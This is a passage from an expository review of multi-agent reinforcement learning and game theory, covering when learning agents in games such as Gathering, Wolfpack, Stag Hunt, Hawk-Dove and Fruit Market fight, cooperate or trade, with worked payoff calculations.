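Gathering always has two agents, so a field that can feed both remains abundant indefinitely. If well-fed agents multiplied, the same field might soon be unable to feed them all, so abundance would depend on the supply per agent. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied a different setting, in which AI agents independently choose whether to try to use a shared resource. He found that the ratio of capacity to population determined whether more sophisticated agents made the group better or worse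 off. When the resource was scarce, adding reinforcement learning increased the risk of overload. The agents could not attack one another, so the finding concerns crowding rather than the elimination of rivals.

Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, made population size respond to success. The name refers to Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that rising incomes lead to rising populations. Agents live on many separate copies of a world, called islands, and belong to species whose members share one neural network. After each episode, a species sends more of its members to the islands where they earned more. If $\phi_i$ is the average return on island *i* and $\mu_i$ is the share of the species sent there, the shares settle when

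$$\phi_i - \eta \log \mu_i$$

is the same for every island. The second term, whose strength is set by $\eta$, keeps some members on the less rewarding islands. An island that offers better returns attracts more agents, and if food there is limited, the newcomers push the returns back down. In this way rising populations eventually use up the gains from learning, and agents have to find better strategies just to keep their earnings level.

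In one of the games, agents are young clams that swim out from a shared starting area and settle on the sea floor. An adult clam earns reward by filtering food, but clams whose shells touch get nothing. Crowding forced the agents to spread out until they found rich feeding patches far from the start. Agents trained alone did not find these patches consistently. In most runs, the population of the best-performing islands settled at around 32.

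In another game, agents eat shrubs and do better by specialising in one type. Populations with four species reached the same size as populations with one, but grew more slowly and earned more per agent. A larger population does not have to leave everyone equally poor if its members can divide the work.

The total number of agents was fixed at 960, so an island's population could grow only if agents came from elsewhere. The study shows how success can reduce abundance, but it could not show whether fighting would follow, because neither game had an action for attacking.

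The invented apple field gives some idea of what to expect. When apples return after 10 steps, the field feeds two agents fully, and neither gains by removing a peaceful rival. If a third arrives, each gets 0.33 apples per step, and removing one rival would raise that to 0.5. The 25-step attack is now worthwhile, because the attacker loses 1.33 apples but can expect to gain 1.83. With a fourth agent, the attack is no longer worthwhile, because three survivors share the freed food and the attacker loses 1 apple to gain 0.92. Population growth therefore ends abundance, but further growth makes removing any single rival less worthwhile.

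This second effect is weaker when removal is permanent, because an attacker that values future rewards then gains for the rest of the game. In the same example, killing a rival is worthwhile with up to 13 agents on the field, assuming no new agent replaces the rival. If the extra food leads to new births, it lasts only until the new agents start eating.

*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) describes a world that could test these effects together, since its agents can gather food and water, attack and reproduce. Their rewards depend on how many genes they share with others. The paper makes two predictions but reports no experiments testing them. When resources are plentiful, agents should cooperate with anyone who shares at least one gene and be indifferent to those who share none. When resources are scarce, distant relatives should become enemies,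 because helping them uses resources that could go to closer kin.

These arguments all assume that the agents compete for the same food. If some agents can eat others, extra food for the prey can also benefit the predators. *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) simulated evolving populations of predators and prey and varied how quickly food regrew. With faster regrowth, the predator population rose and the prey population fell. The size of the effect is uncertain because runs at the richest food level often ended in extinction, and the comparison uses only 5 of the 13 runs at that level. Even so, the result shows why abundance cannot be expected to protect agents that others can eat.

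## The cost and effectiveness of fighting

Where food is too scarce to keep agents peaceful, fighting may still leave an attacker worse off. This is loosely called "costly combat", which can refer to what an agent gives up to make each attack, the injury it risks, the chance that the attack works, or the harm to the victim. The table shows the effect of changing each of these separately in the earlier worked example, where an attack uses up four steps of foraging, succeeds half the time and removes the rival for 25 steps, with a discount factor of 0.99.

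| Change to the example | Expected gain (apples) | Cost (apples) | Does the attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Each attack also costs 0.2 apples | 0.55 | 0.60 | No |
| One attack in ten injures the attacker, at a cost of 2 apples | 0.55 | 0.60 | No |
| Attacks succeed a quarter of the time | 0.27 | 0.40 | No |
| The victim stays away for 50 steps | 0.98 | 0.40 | Yes |
| The victim pays a fine of 50 points but stays in play | 0 | 0.40 | No |

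A penalty for attacking and a risk of injury discourage attacks by raising the attacker's cost, *c*, and poor aim discourages them by lowering the chance of success, *p*. Harm to the victim makes attacking more attractive if it keeps the victim away for longer, as a long removal time does in Gathering. A fine on the victim frees no apples, so the attacker gains nothing from it unless the victim learns to keep its distance.

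### Hawks, doves and the risk of injury

The usual model of injury is the Hawk-Dove game, which *Limited Cognitive Abilities and Dominance Hierarchy* (2021) traces to a 1973 analysis of animal contests by John Maynard Smith and George Price. Two animals contest a resource worth *V*. Two doves share it. A hawk takes all of it from a dove, which retreats unhurt. Two hawks fight until one wins the resource and the other suffers an injury that costs *C*, so each can expect (*V* − *C*)/2. With *V* = 4 and *C* = 10, the payoffs are:

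| Payoff to | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −3 | 4 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 |

Let *x* be the share of hawks in a large population whose members meet at random. A hawk expects −3*x* + 4(1 − *x*), or 4 − 7*x*. A dove expects 2(1 − *x*), or 2 − 2*x*. The two are equal when *x* = 0.4. If hawks are rarer than that, they do better than doves and spread, and if they are more common, they do worse and decline. The same steps with letters instead of numbers give

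$$x\,\frac{V-C}{2} + (1-x)\,V = (1-x)\,\frac{V}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \frac{V}{C}$$

whenever *C* exceeds *V*. If *C* is smaller than *V*, being a hawk pays against everyone and the doves disappear.

At the equilibrium, 16 percent of encounters are between two hawks, and each animal's expected payoff is 1.2, compared with 2 in a population of doves. Doubling the cost of injury to 20 halves the share of hawks and cuts fights to 4 percent of encounters. No cost of injury is high enough to eliminate hawks, because a lone hawk among doves never has to fight. In the terms used earlier, injury makes the fear in the game negative and leaves the greed at *V*/2. The resulting game is Chicken, and *Evolutionary games on graphs* notes that Hawk-Dove is mathematically equivalent to it.

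A penalty on each attack is more powerful than a greater loss from injury, since a hawk incurs it even when the dove runs away. If every hawk loses *a* at every meeting, the equilibrium share of hawks becomes (*V* − 2*a*)/*C*. With the original numbers, a penalty of 1 reduces the share of hawks as much as doubling the loss from injury. A penalty above 2, half the value of the resource, makes attacking strictly dominated.

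The game also has two equilibria in which one player is always a hawk and the other always a dove. Two learning agents that meet repeatedly might well settle into one of these. Nobody would get hurt, so the peace measure would be perfect, even though one agent would take all the food.

In larger groups, a smaller cost of injury is enough for some doves to survive. In *Evolutionary dynamics of N-person Hawk-Dove games* (2017), doves and hawks coexist once the cost exceeds *R*/(*N* − 1), where *R* is the value of the resource and *N* is the group size. For a resource worth 4, the threshold is 4 in a pair and 1 in a group of five. Above the threshold, the share of doves rises with both the cost and the group size.

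In other models, a higher cost of conflict doesn't reliably make conflict rarer. *The strategy and technology of conflict* analyses a bargaining game in which the probability of conflict rises with its cost over some ranges and falls over others. When the cost is low and striking first brings a large advantage, aggression by one side gives the other more reason to be aggressive. Otherwise, it gives the other side less reason, as in the Hawk-Dove game.

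### When fighting to the death pays

Some animals fight until one of them dies. In *The evolution of fatal fighting* (1990), Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar modelled a contest in which animals assess each other as they fight, until one gives up or dies. They found that an important factor in fatal fighting is the value of the contested resource relative to the value of the animal's future.

Suppose an animal can fight a rival to the death over a resource worth *V*, with an even chance of winning. If it walks away, it keeps its future, worth *F*. If it fights, it expects (*V* + *F*)/2, since it gets both if it wins and nothing if it loses. Fighting is therefore better when *V* exceeds *F*. For a resource worth 4, an animal should fight if its future is worth 3 but not if its future is worth 10.

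Agents in Gathering risk far less, because the loser of a fight comes back after a time-out. Permanent removal would increase both the loss from defeat and the gain from victory, because the defeated agent would never return. For example, an agent that collects 0.1 apples per step beside its rival and 0.15 alone would benefit from a fight to the death only if its chance of winning were above two-thirds, ignoring the cost of attacking. The discount factor does not change this threshold, because it affects the prize and the loss equally. If the prize were a single meal instead, an agent that gave more weight to future rewards would have more to lose by fighting.

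### Weapons too weak to be worth having

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights* (Skaperdas, 1992) showed that strangers who will never meet again and have nobody to enforce an agreement can still remain at peace if their weapons are ineffective. In the paper's model, two players each divide their resources between production and arms. Their output goes into a common pool, and each player's chance of taking the pool depends on how heavily the two are armed.

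Suppose two players each have one unit of resources, which makes one unit of goods, and they compete for the combined pool. If neither arms, the pool is 2 and each has an even chance of winning it, so each expects 1. If one player moves a tenth of its resources into arms, the pool shrinks to 1.9. If weapons are poor and this raises its chance of winning only to 0.52, it expects 0.988 and is better off unarmed. If weapons are good and the chance rises to 0.54, it expects 1.026 and arming is worthwhile.

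More generally, let *s* be the rate at which a player's chance of winning rises with its first small amount of arms. Spending a small amount *e* on arms changes its expected payoff from 1 to

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + s\,e\right)(2 - e) \approx 1 + \left(2s - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)e$$

so the first arms are not worth buying if *s* is below 1/4. As long as further arms add no more than the first did, both players stay unarmed.

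This peace is harder to maintain if one player is much more productive than the other, because the less productive player gives up less by arming. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) analyzes a version in which both players arm. If one is twice as productive as the other and weapons are moderately effective, the less productive player acquires about 1.4 times as many arms and wins 59 percent of the time. Similarly, a foraging agent that is bad at finding apples loses little by spending its time attacking.

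The result also depends on how arms translate into victory. Economists often assume that the chance of winning depends on the ratio of the two arsenals:

$$w_1 = \frac{G_1^m}{G_1^m + G_2^m}$$

Here $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the players' arms and *m* measures how effective weapons are. Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that mutual disarmament can never be an equilibrium under this formula. However small *m* is, a player with a single gun is certain to beat an unarmed opponent. But players still spend less on arms when weapons are less effective. Two equal players spend a fraction *m*/(*m* + 1) of their resources on arms, which is half when *m* is 1 and a fifth when *m* is 0.25.

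Gathering seems closer to the case in which peace is possible, because a player that shoots a peaceful rival gets at most some time alone with the apples, not the whole harvest. But players in Gathering don't pool their harvests, so the time an attacker spends aiming doesn't shrink a shared prize.

The destruction caused by fighting can also favour cooperation. *The Costs of Conflict* compares a model in which fighting destroys a fixed amount with one in which the damage depends on how much the two sides invest in arms. Conflict is more costly and cooperation more likely in the second model.

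### Evolving agents with weaker attacks

Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) directly tested the effectiveness of attacks in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, using a simulation with no reward signal. Agents live on a grid and need water, energy and biomass (the material their bodies are made of) to survive. An agent that gathers enough can produce a child, whose neural network is a copy of the parent's with small random changes. Agents do not learn during their lifetimes, but behaviour that helps them survive and reproduce spreads through the population. The largest runs had more than 60,000 agents alive at once.

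An attack hits every agent in a 3-by-3 square in front of the attacker. Dead agents drop the resources they were carrying, which the killer can then eat. In Gathering, by contrast, a hit gives the attacker only the chance to pick more apples.

Agents have at most 10 health points, and the standard attack takes away all 10, so it always kills. Bejjani and colleagues also tried attacks that take away 5 or 2.5, in a world of 256 by 256 squares, with four runs at each strength. Halving the damage sharply reduced both the number of attacks per agent and the number of kills per attack. Agents spent more of their time moving and eating, and the population grew larger. Halving the damage again made little difference. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that natural selection favours attacking less when attacks are less useful, so agents with weak attacks never become very good at them.

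Kills per attack fell partly because a healthy victim now takes two hits to kill instead of one. The fall in attacks is better evidence that the agents stopped relying on killing for food, since they would otherwise have needed to attack more often.

Eyesight also makes attacks more effective, but it had the opposite effect on how often agents attacked. Bejjani and colleagues compared agents that could see a 7-by-7 patch around them with agents that could sense only the resources in their own square and which way they were facing. In worlds of 512 by 512 squares, the averages were:

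| | Sighted agents | Blind agents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions that were attacks | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Kills per 100 attacks | 75 | 38 |
| Average population | 16,345 | 7,323 |

Sighted agents could presumably tell when there was nobody to hit. They were also better at finding food, so they gave up more food when they attacked instead of foraging. Multiplying the two rates suggests that they made about 11 kills per 1,000 actions, against 17 for blind agents. Their world was safer, but by much less than the threefold difference in attacks implies. The figures for blind agents varied widely between runs.

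In another test, children started life with 1 health point instead of 5, and all agents healed more slowly. Agents attacked less often, though about as many died per attack. Since a full-strength attack kills even the healthiest agent, the change did not make victims easier to kill. Bejjani and colleagues think that frail young agents had to concentrate on feeding themselves, so they would lose more by spending time on attacks.

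When weaker attacks let more agents live, the survivors attacked less even though they still had to share limited resources, so the peace did not come from plentiful food. Populations tended toward a carrying capacity, the number of agents that the available resources can support. Bejjani and colleagues showed this most clearly in a beach world where agents could not attack. Whether the population started at 128 agents or 8,192, it reached a similar size within 50,000 steps. Later it varied from run to run, as agents evolved different ways of finding food.

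### Experiments that put a price on firing

The simulation varied how well attacks worked but not how much an attacker lost by attacking. Most reinforcement-learning experiments also keep that amount fixed.

Hughes and colleagues gave agents a fining beam in both Harvest (the apple commons) and Cleanup (the river-cleaning game). When a beam hits, the agent that fired loses 1 point and the target loses 50. When it misses, neither loses anything. They report no runs with other values, so their results don't show how much less agents would fire if they lost 5 or 10 points per hit.

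When an agent is penalized only for shots that hit, poor aim lowers both the expected gain from firing and the expected penalty, because both depend on how often it hits. If firing took no time, an attack worth making with perfect aim would therefore still be worth making with terrible aim. Inaccuracy discourages firing only because a miss wastes a step. Penalizing every shot would make inaccuracy a much stronger deterrent.

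*Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020) comes closer to a test by switching the beam off. Its agents grow several types of berries and benefit from settling on one type as a group. They did this more thoroughly when they could not zap each other. In another version, walls divided the map into four quarters joined at the middle, and agents zapped each other more. Walls make it harder to dodge, which raises *p*, but they also force agents to compete for nearby berries, which raises *b*. The experiment cannot separate the two effects.

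These results suggest that learners respond to how easily they can attack, but don't show how aggression changes as the penalty for attacking increases. The obvious experiment would be to train agents in Gathering with a reward penalty for every shot, and raise the penalty from zero until they stop firing.

### Weak weapons and weak punishment

Penalizing attacks or making them ineffective may also protect aggressors, because their victims need the same weapons to fight back. Whether this protection outweighs the benefit of discouraging attacks depends on what the weapons are for and how the designer discourages them.

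In the first row of the table, the attacker gains 0.55 apples from the attack and loses 0.40 by making it. If the victim finds its attacker half the time and fires back with the same accuracy, the attacker loses another 0.55 apples on average, because a hit removes it for 25 steps, in which it would have collected about 2.2 apples. This cancels the gain and leaves the attacker 0.40 apples worse off.

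If every agent's aim gets worse, the gain and the loss from attacking shrink together, so attacking remains unprofitable.

Penalizing every attack is more dangerous, because a small penalty can be worse than none. Retaliation, like the original attack, gains 0.55 from time alone with the apples, but suppose the victim loses 0.50 because it has to search for its attacker. Adding a penalty of 0.10 to every attack raises that loss to 0.60, so victims stop retaliating. The original aggressor loses only 0.50, including the penalty, and gains 0.55, so aggression becomes profitable once it no longer provokes retaliation. The penalty would have to exceed 0.15 to deter the aggressor without the victim's help.

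Weak weapons are a clearer problem when the offence doesn't involve a weapon, such as taking too many apples from a shared orchard. *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* states the condition for deterrence: the expected punishment must leave an offender no better off than if it had followed the rules. If overharvesting brings 2 extra apples and the fine is 10, a beam that hits half the time is enough to deter it, but one that hits a tenth of the time is not. Hughes and colleagues found that in Harvest, a single agent trained to dislike earning less than others could fine overharvesters often enough to make the group's harvest sustainable. Its weapon was powerful and took little of its own reward to use, and fines used up a large part of what the group earned.

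In *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) varied how much payoff a punisher lost and how much the punished player lost. They put 10,000 Q-learners on a square grid, where each played a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. In each round, a cooperator had a 20 percent chance of punishing all its defecting neighbours, and it lost payoff for each one it punished.

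Without any punishment, about 47 percent of the agents cooperated. When punishers gave up little of their own payoff, cooperation rose steadily with the size of the penalty. When they gave up 0.4 per target, in a game where mutual cooperation yields 1, cooperation collapsed to almost nothing unless the penalty was large enough. In the runs shown, cooperation collapsed with a penalty of 0.62 and became widespread with one of 0.63. Near such thresholds, the outcome could also depend on chance or on the population's history. With a penalty of 1, populations that started out cooperating kept cooperating even when punishers gave up amounts at which populations of defectors never began to cooperate.

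The experiment supports the objection, but its design makes the danger look greater than it is. Cooperating agents punished automatically, so they could avoid the cost of punishing only by defecting. If they had been able to cooperate without punishing, a high cost might have ended the punishment but left some of the cooperation in place.

A designer could also give defenders an advantage. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe contests in which a defender with the same arms as its attacker wins more than half the time. In a grid world, this could mean a beam that works only for agents on their own territory, or one that carries no penalty when fired at an agent that has just attacked. Such a rule would lower *p* or raise *c* for the aggressor while leaving the victim free to retaliate.

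## Tasks that need a partner: Wolfpack, stag hunts and trade

Weapons that are weak or that reduce an agent's reward when used can stop it from attacking its rival, but they give it no reason to keep the rival around. A task that needs a partner does, because it raises *k*, the partner's value in the reward balance.

### Hunting in Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues studied the value of a partner in Wolfpack, the companion game to Gathering. Two wolves, each an independent Q-learner, chase a prey across a grid. When one wolf touches the prey, both receive $r_{\text{team}}$ if the other is within a set distance, called the capture radius. Otherwise, the wolf that made the capture receives $r_{\text{lone}}$. The rule reflects the idea that scavengers may steal the carcass from a lone wolf, while two wolves can guard it.

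The average number of wolves per capture rose with both the team reward and the capture radius. The effect of the team reward is better evidence of cooperation, because two wolves chasing the same prey are often fairly near each other, so a larger radius counts more wolves as present even if they hunt exactly as before.

The wolves learned to cooperate in two ways. Either they found each other first and then hunted together, or one wolf found the prey and waited for the other to arrive before touching it.

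To estimate payoff matrices, Leibo and colleagues took cooperative policies from worlds with a large radius and a large team reward, and defecting policies from worlds where both were small. The matrices included Chicken, Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma. A wolf that waits beside the prey for a partner that never comes wastes its time, which could create fear. Greed could arise because a wolf can strike at once and still collect the team reward if its partner is following it around.

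However, neither wolf can remove the other, so Wolfpack shows the value of a partner but doesn't directly test elimination. Defecting means hunting alone, and a wolf that strikes immediately does well because its partner is still there. Greed in Wolfpack therefore doesn't imply that a wolf would gain by killing its partner.

### When a partner is worth the prey it takes

An invented example shows when a wolf would benefit from keeping its partner. A lone wolf makes a capture worth 1 every 40 steps, so it earns 0.025 per step. When there are two wolves, one of them makes a capture every 25 steps. If the other is too far away, only the captor earns anything, and each wolf is the captor half the time.

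| Captures with both wolves in range | Reward per step if each then gets 1 | Reward per step if each then gets 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| A quarter | 0.025 | 0.035 |
| Half | 0.030 | 0.050 |
| All | 0.040 | 0.080 |

A wolf whose partner always hunts elsewhere would earn 0.005 more per step without that partner, which competes with it for prey. If each wolf gets 1 for a shared capture, the partner makes up for the prey it takes once it is in range for a quarter of the captures. If each gets 2, the partner only needs to be in range for one capture in twelve.

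The rule that both wolves receive the full reward matters a great deal. If they split a reward of 1 equally, each would receive 0.020 per step however closely they hunted together. Hunting with a partner would then be worthwhile only if the pair caught prey more than twice as often as a lone wolf, or at least once every 20 steps.

Suppose the wolves could make the 25-step attack from the earlier worked example. Even against a partner that never helps, the attacker would gain 0.055 and lose 0.08, a net loss. If the partner never came back, the gain would rise to 0.25 and the attack would be worthwhile. But if the partner is in range for half the captures and the team reward is 2, the attacker would lose 0.025 per step while the partner was away, so the attack would not be worthwhile however long the removal lasted.

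### The behaviour that is harder to learn

Leibo and colleagues also changed the learners while keeping the rules the same:

| Change to the learner | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Larger neural network | More firing | Less lone hunting |
| Larger store of past experience | Less firing | Less lone hunting |
| Higher discount factor | More firing | More lone hunting |

Larger networks had opposite effects in the two games because the harder behaviour is different in each. In Gathering, fighting takes more skill than foraging. In Wolfpack, a wolf can chase the prey while ignoring its partner, but it has to track the partner to hunt with it. A larger network helps with the behaviour that depends on the other agent, which is aggression in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack.

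The store of experience held either 100,000 or a million steps. A larger store gives an agent more examples of how the other behaves. Leibo and colleagues think this helps a Gathering agent with dodging more than with aiming. In Wolfpack, it gives the wolves more opportunity to learn to coordinate.

Wolves in Wolfpack hunted together less when a higher discount factor made them give more weight to future rewards. This is harder to explain than the effect in Gathering, where a high discount factor encourages firing because the extra apples come later. In Wolfpack, cooperating means waiting for a larger reward, so one might expect a higher discount factor to encourage it. Leibo and colleagues offer an explanation only for Gathering.

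An agent with a small network may hunt alone in Wolfpack, or stay peaceful in Gathering, because it hasn't mastered the alternative. In a world with both a joint task and a weapon, a larger network could make agents better at both cooperating and killing, and neither game shows which effect would be stronger.

### Why selfish learners hunt alone

A learner that is perfectly able to hunt with a partner may still give it up, because joint hunting is risky. In a Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone. One that goes after the stag by itself gets nothing, or gets hurt. Suppose a hunter expects its partner to cooperate with probability *q*. With the payoffs R, S, T and P defined earlier, going for the stag is the better choice if

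$$qR + (1-q)S > qT + (1-q)P \quad\Rightarrow\quad q > q^* = \frac{P-S}{(R-T)+(P-S)}$$

The threshold *q*\* rises with fear, P − S. In the Stag Hunt shown earlier, where R is 4, S is 0, T is 3 and P is 1, the threshold is one half.

In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) use the threshold to explain which outcome agents learn. Each agent makes the best choice given its current estimate of *q*, then updates that estimate based on what its partner did. If both estimates start above the threshold, both agents hunt the stag, which raises their estimates, so they keep hunting together. If both start below it, the agents settle for hares. If one starts above and the other below, the outcome depends on the details of the learning rule.

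Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, proved a related result for policy gradient, a method that repeatedly shifts an agent's action probabilities in whatever direction raises its expected reward. They kept R, T and P at the values above and made hunting alone much worse. When each agent starts with a random probability of going for the stag, the chance that they learn to hunt together is at most 1 − (*q*\*)². This is simply the chance that at least one of them starts above the threshold. (Their formula looks different but is equivalent.)

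| Payoff for hunting the stag alone | Threshold *q*\* | Upper limit on the chance of learning to hunt together |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.86 | 27% |
| −20 | 0.95 | 9% |
| −50 | 0.98 | 4% |
| −100 | 0.99 | 2% |

Tang and colleagues also ran ten trials at each of these payoffs with PPO, a policy gradient method. Agents rarely learned to hunt the stag, and did so less often as the loss grew. With a payoff of −20, an agent whose partner cooperates half the time averages −8 from hunting the stag and 2 from hunting the hare. It learns to avoid the stag, so its partner has less reason to cooperate.

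The agents' caution has some value when a partner is unreliable. An experiment in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) varied how strongly agents avoided risk. The least cautious pairs hunted the stag and earned team returns near 60, while the most cautious pairs hunted hares and earned about 20. But when a partner behaved erratically, the stag hunters' returns fell sharply, while the hare hunters' returns barely changed.

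A designer can make joint hunting easier to learn by reducing the loss from a failed attempt. It also helps if agents discover the benefits of cooperation by accident. In one of Peysakhovich and Lerer's grid games, an agent earns 1 point for picking a plant, two agents earn 5 points each for stepping on a stag together, and an agent that meets the stag alone loses points. The stag moves toward the nearest agent, so an exploring agent usually meets it alone and learns to avoid it. In a version where the stag fled, agents never learned to hunt it because they rarely stepped on it together by chance.

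In another of their games, a young plant gives 1 point to whoever picks it, while a mature plant gives 2 points to both players. Exploring agents often pick mature plants by accident, especially if plants spend most of their lives mature, which makes it easier for them to learn to wait.

Peysakhovich and Lerer also changed the agents, making them value a partner's reward as much as their own. In the two-player matrix game, changing one agent helped almost as much as changing both. But in a five-player game where the lowest effort determined everyone's success, the group coordinated poorly even when all five cared about the others. The more partners a task needs, the less likely it is that all of them will turn up. If a task needs four partners and each is 84 percent likely to turn up, all four will do so only about half the time.

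Tang and colleagues tried a different remedy, reward randomisation. They trained pairs of agents in many copies of a game with randomly altered rewards, tested all the resulting policies in the original game, and trained the best pair further under the original rewards. For the simple Stag Hunt, they proved that the probability of agents learning to hunt together in at least one of *N* random copies is at least 1 − 0.6^*N*, which is over 99 percent for ten copies.

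They also tested the method in Monster-Hunt, a grid game where two agents earn 5 each for catching a monster together, lose 2 for meeting it alone and earn 2 for an apple. Standard policy gradient settled for a lower-paying strategy, while reward randomisation consistently led to joint hunting. Some pairs waited together in one square for the monster, and the best pairs met first and then went after it. The final training used each agent's own original reward, so the original incentives could sustain cooperation even though selfish learners had failed to find it.

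### Partners that can eat each other

None of these hunters can kill a partner, but players can in the two-player version of Agar.io that Tang and colleagues also used. Agar.io is an online game in which cells grow by eating smaller cells. Small computer-controlled cells flee from the players and move faster than they do, so two players catch more by surrounding them. But the players have to stay close together to do this, and the larger can then eat the smaller. A player that loses all its mass is out for the rest of the game.

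In the standard version, a player gains a point for each unit of mass it eats and loses a point for each unit it loses. Selfish learners hunted at first and occasionally cooperated. Then one happened to eat part or all of the other, which brought a large immediate reward, and attacks became more common. Eventually both players learned to avoid the danger by keeping apart and hunting alone, so they lost the benefit of a partner.

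Agents trained with reward randomisation cooperated about twice per game and earned 4.3, compared with 2.8 for a standard learner with an added incentive to explore. The best of several ordinary pairs trained in parallel earned nearly as much, at 3.8, so selfish learners do sometimes learn to cooperate here.

A further test helps to show whether attacking a partner pays. Tang and colleagues switched the opponent halfway through a game, from cooperative to competitive or the reverse, and measured how different policies did in the second half. They were testing an agent that adapts to its opponent, but their results for purely cooperative and purely competitive policies can serve as a rough payoff matrix:

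| Average reward in the second half | Cooperative opponent | Competitive opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative policy | 3.6 | −0.2 |
| Competitive policy | 1.1 | 0.8 |

This is a Stag Hunt, because competing was a poor reply to a cooperative partner but the better reply to a competitive one. Cooperation would be the better choice if the partner cooperated more than about 29 percent of the time (the threshold *q*\*). The averages come from only three training runs, with standard deviations from 0.5 to 1.2, and the advantage of competing against a competitor is less certain than that of cooperating with a cooperator. A competitive policy also does more than attack, so the matrix doesn't isolate the return from eating a partner.

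In a more aggressive version, players lost no points when someone ate them. Learners trained by the two comparison methods never cooperated and earned a little over 3, while reward randomisation reached 8.9. The best starting policies came from a copy of the game in which eating the other player earned nothing, and cooperation survived when Tang and colleagues restored that reward. But the players also learned to take turns splitting off part of their mass for the other to eat, so many of the apparent attacks were voluntary. Each exchange raised their combined score because the eater gained points and the other lost none, so some of the high score reflects the scoring rule.

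### Trade

A partner can also be valuable because it produces something different. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) built a world called Fruit Market to see whether independent learners would discover trade. Five apple farmers and five banana farmers share a map with both kinds of tree. An apple farmer standing at a ripe apple tree always harvests two apples, but at a banana tree it has a 5 percent chance per step of harvesting two bananas. It earns 1 for eating an apple and 8 for eating a banana. Banana farmers have the reverse harvest chances and rewards.

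Agents post offers, such as two apples for one banana, and the environment swaps the goods when two agents within four squares of each other have compatible offers. The agents quickly learned to harvest the fruit they were good at harvesting and eat the other kind. When the two kinds of tree were equally common, they settled on trading one apple for one banana. When apple trees were twice as common as banana trees, they gave more apples for each banana.

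When an apple farmer trades one apple for one banana, it gives up a fruit worth 1 to it and gets one worth 8. That is a large *k*, but it protects agents only from those who grow the other fruit. Suppose the banana farmers together bring one banana per step to market and the five apple farmers share it equally, at 0.2 each. If an apple farmer could kill a banana farmer, its share would fall to 0.16 and it would lose 0.32 reward per step. If it killed another apple farmer, its share would rise to 0.25 and it would gain 0.40. Fruit Market has no weapons, so nobody has tested this there, but the example suggests that trade could make rivals in the same line of work more tempting targets.

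Agents may also fail to discover a profitable trade. Fruit Market includes a small penalty for going hungry, and when Johanson and colleagues removed it, trade never developed. Apple farmers mostly harvested bananas slowly for themselves and ate their fruit at once, so they had little to offer. They earned much less than agents that faced the penalty, which carried spare fruit and so could discover trade by chance.

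The automatic swap matters too, because it makes theft impossible. When Johanson and colleagues instead let agents drop fruit on the ground or hand it over, the agents almost immediately stopped using those actions. An agent that gave fruit away had no guarantee of getting anything back.

### Cheats, outsiders and tolerated theft

Agents can learn to trade without a protected exchange if they spend enough time together. In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Garbus and Pollack (2023) placed four agents in a world with fruits on one side and greens on the other. An agent earns 0.1 per step for eating one kind of food and 1 for eating both together. At night it is heavily penalized for being away from a central campfire, so it usually has time to visit only one patch by day.

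For about 55,000 rounds of training, the agents gathered food and sat by the fire without trading. Then they began to form pairs. Each agent dropped half a unit of food, and the two swapped places to pick up what the other had left. They always stood at least one square apart, which gave each time to take back its food if the other tried to cheat. When Garbus and Pollack took control of agents and made them cheat in two different ways, the partner protected its food in every pair.

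The agents were less careful with outsiders. A third agent stole food from seven of the eight pairs. In a separate run, two agents shared one patch of fruit, and one of them, the orange agent, had no regular trading partner. The pink agent, which had plenty of greens, dropped some for orange before trading with blue. When Garbus and Pollack stopped pink from leaving the greens, orange got in the way and disrupted the trade. They compare this to tolerated theft, in which an animal gives up food because it isn't worth defending.

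Garbus and Pollack estimate that conceding half a unit of food reduces an agent's reward by 0.5, while a successful exchange adds about 4.5. Pink's need for a partner protected blue, but it also gave pink a reason to remove orange, which the environment did not allow. If pink had a weapon that kept orange away all night, and using it reduced pink's reward by less than the offering did, pink would do better to attack.

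The purpose of a partnership can be to keep others out. In Commons Harvest: Partnership, a test environment described in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), two agents need each other because they must guard two entrances to keep everyone else away from their apples.

Weakening the night penalty reduced trade. Agents stayed out longer to gather both foods themselves and earned less total reward than agents under the harsher penalty. Agents that can manage alone, even poorly, may never learn that they would do better with a partner.

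### When partners are easy to replace

An agent that needs a partner does not necessarily need a particular one. In a predator-prey game from *Fluid-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), predators capture a prey only when two of them are in range. If there are only two predators, they need each other to catch anything, but in a group of three, any two can still capture prey, so losing one may do the others little harm.

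In the earlier worked example, a 25-step attack on a partner worth 0.08 per step was a clear mistake. But suppose the attacker can find a new partner among the agents already present, without giving up any of the food it has freed. It then loses the 0.08 only while it searches:

| Steps to find a new partner | Expected gain from the attack | Does removal pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.43 | Yes |
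| 4 | 0.39 | No |
| 25 or more | −0.33 | No |

If removal is permanent, the freed food lasts much longer, and the attack is worthwhile even if the search takes 73 steps. This changes if the victim's replacement eats as much as the victim did, because the freed food then lasts only until the replacement arrives.

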